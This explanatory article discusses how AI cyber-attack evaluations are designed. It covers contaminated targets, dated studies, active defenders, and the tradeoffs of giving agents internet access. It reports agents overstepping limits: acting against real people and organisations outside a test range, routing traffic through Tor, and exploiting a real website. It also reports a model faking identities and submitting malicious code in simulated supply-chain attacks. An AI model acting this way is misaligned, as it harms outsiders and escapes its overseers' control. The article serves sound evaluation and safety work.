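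In one case, an AI model used progress that a different model had made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning, because a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may make the next one cheaper. It is also a flaw in the test, because if a target still contains the results of an earlier attack, the time and cost measured for the later run are lower than they would be on a clean target.

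The first study's finding about people who used chatbots in 2025 may still be entirely correct, but the practical advice one might have drawn from it no longer held by the time of the second. A company that used the finding in mid-2026 to conclude that unskilled attackers posed little threat would have been relying on evidence about old models and an old way of using them. The NCSC similarly warns that an organisation's cyber risk analysis is probably out of date if it dates from 2025 or earlier.

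Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost more and that results will depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that gets past one team might fail against another, so testers would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the model. AI may also make defenders better, and a test that measures only attack would not capture that improvement.

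### Internet access and the risk of real harm

Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it is less realistic, but providing it can be dangerous. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access while comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. SecurityBrief UK reports that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the range, and that the maintainer of one software project rejected code an agent had submitted. In its monitoring, AISI first noticed unusual transfers through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

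Some runs were misconfigured, which may have made the task harder, but this does not fully explain why agents went outside the permitted scope. Some did so even though they had a valid way to solve the task, so better-built tasks would not have removed the danger.

Irregular had a similar problem on 29 July. According to CyberScoop, a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet during a CTF test, and the models exploited a real website, mistakenly treating it as part of the exercise. The incident showed that skills can carry over from a test to a real target, at least a weak one.

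When the AI Security Institute ran Zero Energy in November, the agents had no internet access at any point. This protects outsiders and stops agents from looking up solutions, but it also means they can't do things a real attacker would, such as download a tool or a program's source code, read the manual for an unfamiliar product or search for a company's employees.

Astra solved Zero Energy despite the restriction, so its success is, if anything, more impressive. Sol's failures are less informative, because Sol might have succeeded if it could have looked something up. The restriction therefore undermines a developer's evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous more than it undermines evidence that a model is dangerous.

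Testers can restore some of the realism by putting copies of manuals, tools and source code inside the closed network. They can also simulate outside services, as AISI did when it studied whether models would attack software projects without permission. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The simulation removes the risk to real systems and maintainers, but AISI has to judge how real maintainers would have responded and whether the model would have acted the same way if the projects had been real.
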